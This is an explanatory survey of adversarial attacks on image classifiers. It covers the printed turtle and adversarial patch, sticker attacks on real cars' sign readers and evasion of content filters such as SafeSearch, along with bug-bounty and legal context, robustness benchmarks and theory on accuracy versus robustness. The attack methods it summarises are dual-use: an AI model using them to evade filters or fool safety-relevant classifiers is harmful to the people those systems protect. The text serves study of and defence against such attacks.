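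The team then printed a turtle and a baseball in plastic and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. The randomly chosen target for the turtle was "rifle". The model labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs, something else wrong in 16%, and a turtle in 2%. For the baseball, whose target was "espresso", the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. The model correctly labelled copies printed without the altered texture every time.

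These results refute the claim that a change of viewpoint always undoes the effect. We can't estimate from them how often the method would work on a random object, because the team printed only two. The team also chose viewpoints by walking around the objects, not by sampling at random. Covering more views required larger alterations. The average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for the simulated objects than for the flat photographs, and some of the alterations are plainly visible.

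News coverage often said the turtle had fooled "Google's AI". It fooled Inception-v3, an open model to which the researchers had white-box access. They did not report testing the turtle on Cloud Vision.

### A sticker that works in any scene

The turtle's texture works only on that turtle. Google researchers then gave up on disguising the change and made a printed sticker that works almost anywhere. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, averaged over photographs and positions as well as viewing conditions:

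$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

The function $A$ rotates or resizes the patch $p$ according to $t$ and pastes it into photograph $x$ at position $l$. The patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount. The attacker does not need to know the scene, the lighting or the camera angle in advance, so one person could design a patch and others could print it.

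In the best-known example, a classifier's label changes from "banana" to "toaster" once the patch is in the picture. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, reports that the patch fooled several ImageNet classifiers in both white-box and black-box tests. The printed demonstration used VGG16, an open classifier that Google did not make.

The attack works partly because an ImageNet classifier has to pick one top label even when a picture contains two things. A striking sticker can therefore displace "banana" as the top label even if the model still detects the banana. On a service that returns ten labels, the same sticker might add "toaster" and leave "banana" on the list.

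### Signs and real cars

Traffic signs are the usual example of why physical attacks might matter. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, in which printed signs consistently fooled one car's sign reader in real driving conditions. Success on one car is weak evidence that such attacks work on others, though, and in the most informative later test they mostly failed.

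Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 or 2024. Each attack puts stickers on a sign to stop a car from detecting it. Because the cars' own software is secret, they prepared each attack on two open models as surrogates. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign.

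The team drove each car past the sign three times on the roof of a car park. Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar research models. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. But the two combinations that worked, both against stop signs on the same car model, succeeded on all three runs.

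Wang and colleagues think one cause is the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment the car might detect the sign.

Suppose a car remembers any sign it detects and has ten independent chances to detect a particular one. A sticker that works 90% of the time at each chance will hide the sign throughout only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). Memory helps an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there. If that attack has a 10% chance of working at each of ten moments, it will work at least once 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% would hide a sign from a car with memory at most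 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't explain the pattern in the study's results. The one car that did not retain hidden signs resisted every attack, while the vulnerable car retained signs for a minute. Differences between the cars' models and the surrogate models probably matter at least as much.

The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. They drove at 5 mph, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 30 mph they would take less than 4 seconds and have far fewer chances to detect the sign. The team did not test these cars against attacks that create false signs, although by its own analysis those should be easier.

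More recent work is still mostly on research models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches placed along the edges of traffic signs. Its physical test used signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from several distances and angles. The attack remained partly effective as the distance and angle varied, and some of the signs also fooled other models. But the test used the samples that had transferred best in digital tests, and the printed signs were much smaller than real ones.

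### Would a real attacker bother?

Even if a physical attack works, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* with a photograph of a fallen sign. Knocking a sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain, including Goodfellow, who had helped found the field they were criticising.

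Their target was a large group of papers on defences, more than fifty by their count. These papers assume that the attacker gets a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked what attackers in real situations are free to do:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with a change nobody could detect | They found no convincing case |
| A given picture or video, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match without paying |
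| Anything that looks normal to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries certain content | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed and don't mind odd cropping or a large border, so the attacker doesn't need to make subtle changes. A spammer can design a picture from scratch instead of altering somebody else's.

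This argument implies that image classifiers are not safe enough. If real attackers have more freedom than the usual budget allows, a model that fails at 16/255 will also fail against them, and even a model that withstands 16/255 may fail. Gilmer and colleagues object to treating the small budget as a measure of security. They also doubt that a stop-sign classifier would be worth having if it resisted tiny changes but did worse on ordinary signs.

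Gilmer and colleagues' stop-sign example is less decisive than it looks, because people notice a fallen sign and put it back up, and human drivers may miss it too. A sticker that affects only self-driving cars could stay in place for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker avoid detection for longer or deny the attack, but say it is rarely essential.

In their position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues observe that thousands of papers have shown machine-learning models to be vulnerable, yet people who run such systems remain sceptical of the research. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to work more closely with practitioners.

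The evidence that such attacks matter little in practice is strongest for network security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies systems that detect intruders in computer networks, repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade one. It adds that outsiders cannot see the model or send it test queries.

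For Google's image services, inconvenience is a weaker reason to expect attackers to ignore computed images than it is for network intrusion. Anyone can send pictures to Cloud Vision or Gemini, and Cai and colleagues' attack on Cloud Vision needed only about three calls per picture.

Whether an attacker computes gradients may also matter less than the slogan suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best one. The attack would otherwise follow much the same steps. Guo and colleagues' SimBA already worked roughly this way.

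### Who gains from a wrong label?

The case for concern is strongest for filters. Someone who wants to post forbidden pictures controls the file completely, can keep trying, and succeeds as soon as one version gets through. No camera or change of angle disrupts the manipulation. In Alecci and colleagues' test of Google's SafeSearch filter, the most effective colour change got 6.3% of explicit pictures through. Even this low failure rate, if it held, would let through 63,000 of every million such pictures uploaded.

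Attackers also have an obvious reason to fool identity checks. Athalye and colleagues describe earlier work in which printed glasses frames made a face-recognition model identify the wearer as a specific other person, at least in portraits taken from the front. Gilmer and colleagues reply that where a guard is watching, a good prosthetic disguise would work better because it fools the guard too. That argument doesn't apply to a stolen phone or an unattended door, where the attacker can hold anything up to the camera.

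Attacks on cars could do the most harm, but the motive for them is less clear. Few people profit from making strangers run a stop sign, and those who want to cause harm have easier ways to do it. A car's designers must also plan for missing signs, because signs sometimes fall down or are never put up.

### What has actually happened

People have evaded automatic detectors for gain in at least four well-documented settings. Spammers have put their text into specially made images to get past email filters. Pirates have cropped films, re-filmed them from a screen, or hidden them inside 360-degree videos to get past YouTube's copyright checks. Malware authors encrypt their programs and vary the code that decrypts them. Phishing pages have got past detectors in use, sometimes just by leaving out the logo the detector would have checked.

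All four are widespread practices, and none depends on a computed change to the pixels. There appear to be no well-attested crimes that used a computed adversarial image.

That zero deserves some weight, because researchers have published methods since 2013 and criminals have had time to copy them. But it is weaker evidence than a zero for bank robberies would be, because a picture that gets past a filter usually leaves no record that it should have been blocked. Even if a company found one, it might not recognise a change of a few steps per pixel, and it would have little reason to announce it.

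### Bug bounties, standards and law

Google comes closest to a public position on this question in its rules for paying outside researchers who report flaws. Its criteria for AI products (Google, 2023) include a category called "adversarial perturbation", meaning inputs that reliably produce a highly unexpected output. A report qualified if an attacker could reliably cause a misclassification in a security control and use it for malicious purposes or gain. Wrong labels that offered no convincing attack and no feasible way to harm Google or its users did not qualify.

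Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still included these criteria in March 2025 and offered $100 to $13,337 for abuse-related reports. A report that a photograph of skiers had been labelled "dog" would probably have earned nothing. A report of a dependable way to get past a content filter would have had a better chance of a reward, if Google counted the filter as a security control.

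In October 2025 Google moved AI bug reports to a new bounty programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, said the company had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what the new rules cover, including attacks that change a victim's account, leak private data or steal a model's parameters. The list does not mention misclassified images, so a report about one would now most likely have to show that the error leads to a listed harm.

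The US standards agency NIST takes the threat of adversarial images seriously but does not say how common such attacks are. Its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies them as "evasion" attacks, which alter the input to a trained model. It separates these from "poisoning" attacks, which tamper with the training data or the model itself, and from attacks on privacy. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance that gives companies a shared vocabulary and describes possible defences.

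Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The article also explicitly requires measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A good test score alone would therefore not satisfy it. But the article doesn't specify how large a manipulation a system must withstand or how accurate it must remain under attack, so providers and standards bodies will have to work out what counts as appropriate.

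As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement, education and hiring. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products or used as their safety components, the law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

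Even then, Article 15 will not cover several of the examples in this debate. A general image-labelling service is not high-risk merely because it labels images. The Act's high-risk list also excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone. Cars come under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

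## Does benchmark accuracy carry over to ordinary photographs?

A model that beats another on ImageNet will probably beat it on other photographs too, though both may score much lower. In 2019, models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on new pictures collected in almost the same way as ImageNet, and 40 to 45 points on household objects in odd positions. The best models of 2025 lose far less. But even a perfect ranking on ordinary photographs would not predict how well models resist attacks, because an attacker chooses each change to fool the particular model.

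### A second ImageNet

By 2019 researchers had been tuning their models against the same 50,000 validation photographs for years, so the high scores might have partly depended on those particular photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original procedure to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals, gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 pictures, ten for each category.

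Every model did worse on it. Inception-v3 fell from 78.0% to 66.1%, and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted the new scores:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A model that scores 70% on the original photographs should score 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% should score 68.6%, so a 10-point lead grows to 11.1 points. If later models had improved mainly by fitting the old test set, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues therefore thought overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop, though they could not rule out a form of it that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

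The researchers favor the explanation that the new pictures were slightly harder. On average, 73% of workers agreed that a new picture showed the named object, compared with 71% for the originals, so the two sets looked well matched. When the team instead picked the ten pictures per category with the most agreement, models scored about 2 percentage points higher than on the original test. All versions of the new test set had correct labels and came from the same pool of pictures, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them.

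### Noise, blur and weather

ImageNet-C tests models on pictures with accidental kinds of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made it by altering the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*). Models are not allowed to train on these corruptions.

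Fog hides more than a change in brightness does, so the score compares each model with AlexNet on the same corruption. For corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ as the error rate at severity $s$, it is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The final score is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet gets 100 by definition, and lower is better.

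ResNet-50, then a standard model, scored 76.7. It made 45% fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%) but only about 23% fewer on damaged ones. It did worse on impulse noise, which resembles the speckles that fooled Cloud Vision in 2017, scoring 83. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that models had become more accurate without getting much better at withstanding damage.

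### Photographs chosen because models fail

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that models get wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They chose 200 ImageNet categories that are hard to confuse and downloaded pictures of them from sites such as Flickr and the wildlife site iNaturalist. They discarded a picture if either of two ResNet-50 models labelled it correctly in any of ten crops or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear photographs by hand.

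For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 pictures. The models' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the team chose 80 of those. The full set has 7,500 pictures.

A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of these photographs correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same categories. The team put human accuracy at about 90%. Models of other designs also failed on many of the same pictures. Many mistakes seemed to come from the background, such as labelling a snowy picture "shovel". In a video of a swimming alligator, a model's label for the animal changed from one frame to the next, and the wrong labels included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

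ImageNet-A shows that many models can fail on the same clear photographs. It doesn't measure how common such photographs are, because its filter removed pictures that were too easy, including 89% of the dragonfly pictures. The 2.17% is therefore not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use.

### Household objects in odd positions

Photographs that people post online usually show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues removed these regularities by having 5,982 online workers photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker followed instructions in a phone app on which of four rooms to use, how to turn the object and which of three angles to photograph it from. The team kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which match ImageNet categories.

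On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 scored 29%, and retraining its last layer on 64 ObjectNet pictures per category raised this only to 50%. Seven people averaged around 95% when asked which objects were present.

Barbu and colleagues blame the unusual rooms, rotations and angles, citing gaps of 15 to 20 points between the best and worst settings of each. These gaps are less convincing than they look, because the team ranked the settings separately for each kind of object before averaging. With only about 41 pictures of each object per room, chance would produce a gap of roughly 12 to 15 points between the best and worst rooms even if the room made no difference. That is nearly all of the 15-point gap reported for rooms.

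*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) also argues that ObjectNet pictures often contain several objects, while most ImageNet pictures contain one, so a model may name the wrong object. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as centred and rarely hidden, but a centred mug on a crowded table is still harder to classify than a mug alone. Accuracy does drop sharply on ObjectNet, but it is uncertain how much of the drop comes from the objects' odd positions.

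### Where models stand now

*DINOv3* (2025) compares recent image encoders on all four tests. It keeps each encoder unchanged and trains only a simple final layer on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table includes Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder and DINOv3. The ImageNet-C scores presumably use the AlexNet scale described above.

| Test | Model of 2019 or earlier | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder | DINOv3 | People |
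|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.9% (PNASNet) | 89.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% | – |
| ImageNetV2 | 72.2% (PNASNet) | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.4% | – |
| ImageNet-C (lower is better) | 76.7 (ResNet-50) | 30.0 | 22.7 | 19.6 | – |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2% (ResNet-50) | 84.6% | 89.0% | 86.9% | about 90% |
| ObjectNet | 29% (ResNet-152) | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.0% | about 95% |

ImageNet-A once caused the largest drop in accuracy of the four, but it is now close to solved. Some of that progress may come from models having seen the pictures, since the originals were already online and recent encoders train on huge collections of web images. ObjectNet is better evidence because workers took its photographs for the test, and each picture has a red border so that others can find copies in training sets. Models still trail people on ObjectNet by about 15 points. The usual ObjectNet score covers only some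 of the objects, and *Perception Encoder* (2025) adds a score for all 313.

The makers of large multimodal models rarely publish results on these tests. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* reports 76.4% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 625 categories, compared with 68.7% for the open model Qwen3-VL and 90.1% for EVA-02, a conventional classifier. Correcting the labels raises GPT-4o's accuracy to 82.4% and Qwen3-VL's to 76.7%.

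The nearest equivalent test for the newest commercial models uses visual puzzles, such as jigsaws and folded shapes, instead of photographs. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested models on a standard set and on a set built to differ from it. GPT-6 Astra fell from 92.6% to 80.6%, Gemini 4 Argon from 87.6% to 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, as with ImageNetV2. But they had no special training on the standard set, so they may have scored lower only because the second set is harder.

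### Points scored without the image

In multimodal benchmarks, unlike in ImageNet, the wording of a question can give away its answer. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, without seeing the images, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a popular benchmark of college-level problems. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

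The paper's main experiment looks for patterns in a benchmark's questions by training a language model on the text of some questions and answers, then testing it on the rest, always without images. This training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which covers distances and layouts in videos. That gain must come from regularities in the text, such as one answer being right unusually often for a certain type of question. The training helped little on MMMU, so GPT-4o's 52.3% there probably comes from general knowledge and eliminating implausible options.

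The researchers then removed the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench. A trained model's score without the images fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and the gap between its scores with and without them widened. As a control, they removed the same share of questions at random, which widened the gap less. The predictable questions had therefore masked part of the benefit of seeing the images.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46%. Guessing could produce a figure this high, because five models get five chances at each question. If the multiple-choice questions all had four options, five models guessing independently on those and the yes/no questions would produce at least one right answer on about 2,260 questions.

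Designers can make benchmarks that are hard to pass without seeing the images. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, a model that was not shown the images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 all three times, so most of the 67 were lucky guesses.

### Why rankings survive

The best argument for benchmarks is how precisely they predict results on new photographs. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. After they rescaled the accuracies, a straight line fitted them with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. They found similar lines for satellite photographs from later years and for wildlife cameras in new places. Training a model for longer, or on more of the same data, only moved it along the line. Someone choosing a model for ordinary photographs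 can therefore learn a lot from an ImageNet score, even if the accuracy in use turns out lower.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct label is $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the accuracy is

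$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Undoing $\Phi$ puts accuracies on the probit scale, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On that scale, accuracy rises in a straight line with skill on any test set, so the scores on two test sets also form a straight line. If one set is harder but equally varied, every classifier loses the same amount. The ImageNetV2 results come close to this:

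| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| Inception-v3 (2015) | 78.0% | 66.1% | 11.9 | 0.36 |
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 89.1% | 81.6% | 7.5 | 0.33 |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | 89.3% | 81.6% | 7.7 | 0.34 |

The newer models lose fewer points on ImageNetV2, as the line predicts for more accurate models. Beyond that gain in accuracy, they are not noticeably more robust to the change of test set.

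### Where the line breaks

The relation fails for some changes. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from another hospital, which used different staining and equipment. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. For small photographs with added Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

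How encoders compare also depends on the test. *DINOv3* reports that AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP both score 87.9% on ImageNet and are within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNetV2, but on ImageNet-A AIMv2 scores 74.5% and EVA-CLIP 81.6%. DINOv2 scores lower than SigLIP 2 on ImageNet but handles the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C better, at 24.1 against 30.0 (lower is better).

Higher benchmark accuracy can even go with lower accuracy on other data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when training labels contain errors and the data contain many irrelevant features. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which may do little harm on the original test but causes mistakes when those features change.

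*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* identifies 1,894 ImageNet pictures whose single correct label differs from the original. EVA-02, which ranks first of 13 models on the original labels, ranks twelfth on these pictures with 26.8% accuracy. InternVL3.5, an open multimodal model that ranks eleventh on the original labels, comes first with 39.0%. The comparison puts EVA-02 at a disadvantage because repeating the original label always counts as a mistake, but it suggests that a high benchmark score can partly reflect skill at predicting the benchmark's errors.

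### Why the line says nothing about attacks

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C test every model on the same pictures. An attack alters pictures to exploit each model's own weaknesses, so the result measures what Hendrycks and Dietterich call the worst case, not the average one.

Miller and colleagues prove that a simple linear classifier's accuracies before and after a change lie close to a line if the direction of the change is random and independent of the classifier. The possible deviation from this line shrinks with the square root of the number of input values, for the same reason that random noise does far less damage than a computed change. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose the direction that affects it most, so the deviation no longer shrinks and the proof gives no reason to expect a line.

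Ordinary models also hardly differ in their robustness to strong attacks. Szegedy and colleagues' search and Ilyas and colleagues' attack on Inception-v3 both succeeded on all or nearly all pictures. If strong white-box attacks reduce both a model with 57% accuracy and one with 83% to almost zero, their ImageNet scores don't help predict which is more secure. Models trained to resist attacks can keep much more of their accuracy, but that depends on the training method, not on the ImageNet score.

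Resistance to attack does not reliably help with ordinary photographs either. Recht and colleagues tested an attack-resistant model on a new version of CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, and found almost exactly the same relationship between old and new accuracy as for other models. On ImageNet-A, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%. Hendrycks and Dietterich had a more favourable result with accidental changes. They found that one defence made a model's labels noticeably steadier under small amounts of noise, blur and movement, even though attackers had already found a way around it.

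## Why do accurate classifiers fail on slightly altered images?

Accurate classifiers fail on slightly altered images largely because training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label. Some of these patterns are so faint that people do not use them and an attacker can easily reverse them. Experiments support this explanation well, but some adversarial images seem to have other causes. Researchers have proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple artificial problem, but not that they must conflict for real photographs, and some evidence suggests they need not.

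### Two kinds of risk

A classifier's ordinary risk is the chance that it mislabels an unaltered picture drawn at random from the data. If $f(x)$ is the label it gives to picture $x$, and $y$ is the correct label, the ordinary risk is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. Accuracy is $1 - R(f)$.

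For the adversarial risk, an attacker first makes the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows to each picture:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\}\Big]$$

Robust accuracy is $1 - R_\varepsilon(f)$. A picture counts as a failure if the classifier $f$ mislabels even one version of it within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original.

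This is why the ordinary risk can be near zero while the adversarial risk is near one. Suppose pictures were points spread evenly along a ruler, and a classifier was wrong on the first hundredth of every millimetre. Its ordinary risk would be 1%. An attacker who could move any point by up to half a millimetre could always reach a wrong stretch, so the adversarial risk would be 100%. Making the wrong stretches narrower would improve accuracy but leave the adversarial risk at 100%.

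Real networks can have a gap almost this large between ordinary and adversarial risk. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It labelled 93.81% of the test pictures correctly, an ordinary risk of about 6%. After an attack with a budget of about 8/255, it labelled none correctly, an adversarial risk of 100%.

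### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a classification problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1. It also has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features, say 10,000. Each weak feature is a random number with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1, so it has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.

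The weak features are very informative when averaged. The average still has mean $0.03y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy alone will rely more on this average than on the strong feature.

Now an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label. The average of the weak features now has mean $-0.03y$, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94. Its sign stays the same, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

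A better classifier can't avoid the conflict. Suppose an example has label +1 and its strong feature is correct. After the attack, its weak features look like those of label −1, so it is statistically identical to an unaltered example with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

The strong feature is wrong in 5% of unaltered examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these examples. Under attack, it can therefore correctly classify at most a fifth of the 95% of examples whose strong feature is correct, which is 19% of the total. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on this data has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the problem itself.

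Experiments on handwritten digits gave a similar result. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way used even pixels that were only weakly related to the label. Giving a classifier more of these pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that the more accurate of 18 ImageNet models were also generally less robust. But those models differed in design as well, so the comparison can't show that higher accuracy made them less robust.

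### Must they conflict for real photographs?

Yang and colleagues replied that real images do not resemble the artificial problem. In the artificial problem, the two classes overlap, so a small change leaves some examples truly ambiguous. If the classes are far enough apart, no small change can turn a member of one into a member of another.

To test this, they measured the distance between pictures with different labels, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value. The attack budget is measured the same way. The table converts their results to steps out of 255.

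| Data set | Typical attack budget | Closest training pictures with different labels | Closest test and training pictures with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the categories | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, once a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures are set aside.

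Yang and colleagues prove that, given such a gap, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It gives each picture the label of the nearest class. Suppose all possible cat pictures are at least 54 steps from every picture of anything else. If an attacker changes a cat picture by 8 steps, the altered picture is within 8 steps of a cat picture and at least 46 from every picture of anything else, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

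The proof is correct, but it is weaker evidence about practice than it may seem. Its classifier requires every possible picture of each class, while a real training set contains only a sample. A new photograph of a cat might be closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog in the training set than to any cat in it. Two unrelated photographs will also nearly always differ by more than 54 steps in at least one of thousands of values, so photographs with random labels would probably pass the same test, apart from near-copies.

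A robust classifier may therefore exist but be hard to learn. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) analyses a case in which the classes are separate and a perfectly robust linear classifier exists. The number of examples needed to find that classifier depends on the number of input values, while finding one that is merely accurate can take far fewer. Experiments by Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks did so on about 93% of its training pictures but only 44% of new ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness to current training methods rather than to the images.

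### Too linear, or too many pixels?

The oldest of the main explanations is that networks are too linear. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with proposing that nearly linear behaviour, combined with a large number of inputs, is a main cause of these failures.

Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, but it can't be the whole cause, because linear classifiers can differ in robustness depending on which features they use. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues invented, the linear classifier that averages the weak features falls to 0.13% accuracy under attack, while the one that uses the strong feature stays at 95%.

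Other researchers attribute these failures to the number of pixels alone. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that applies to any classifier. If the pictures in each class are spread out enough, then as the number of pixels grows, a random picture becomes almost certain to be either misclassified or close to a version that is.

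Real photographs may not meet the theorem's condition about spread. Nearly all possible arrays of pixels look like static, so real photographs must be concentrated in a tiny part of the space. If they are too concentrated, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Errors in noise imply nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial images are to be expected, given how often classifiers fail on noisy pictures. If a classifier mislabels even a few noisy versions of a photograph, it probably also mislabels an image much closer to the original.

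Adding random noise to a photograph moves it a nearly fixed distance in a random direction, so the noisy versions lie close to the surface of a sphere centred on the original. If the classifier is linear, a flat plane separates the images it classifies correctly from those it doesn't, and its error rate on the noisy versions is the share of the sphere's surface beyond the plane. With thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, wherever the equator is drawn. A plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must therefore pass very close to the original, so a small change in the right direction can cause an error.

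For a linear classifier, the distance $d$ from the photograph to the nearest error is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in each value, $\mu$ is the error rate on images with that noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. Distance is now the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values.

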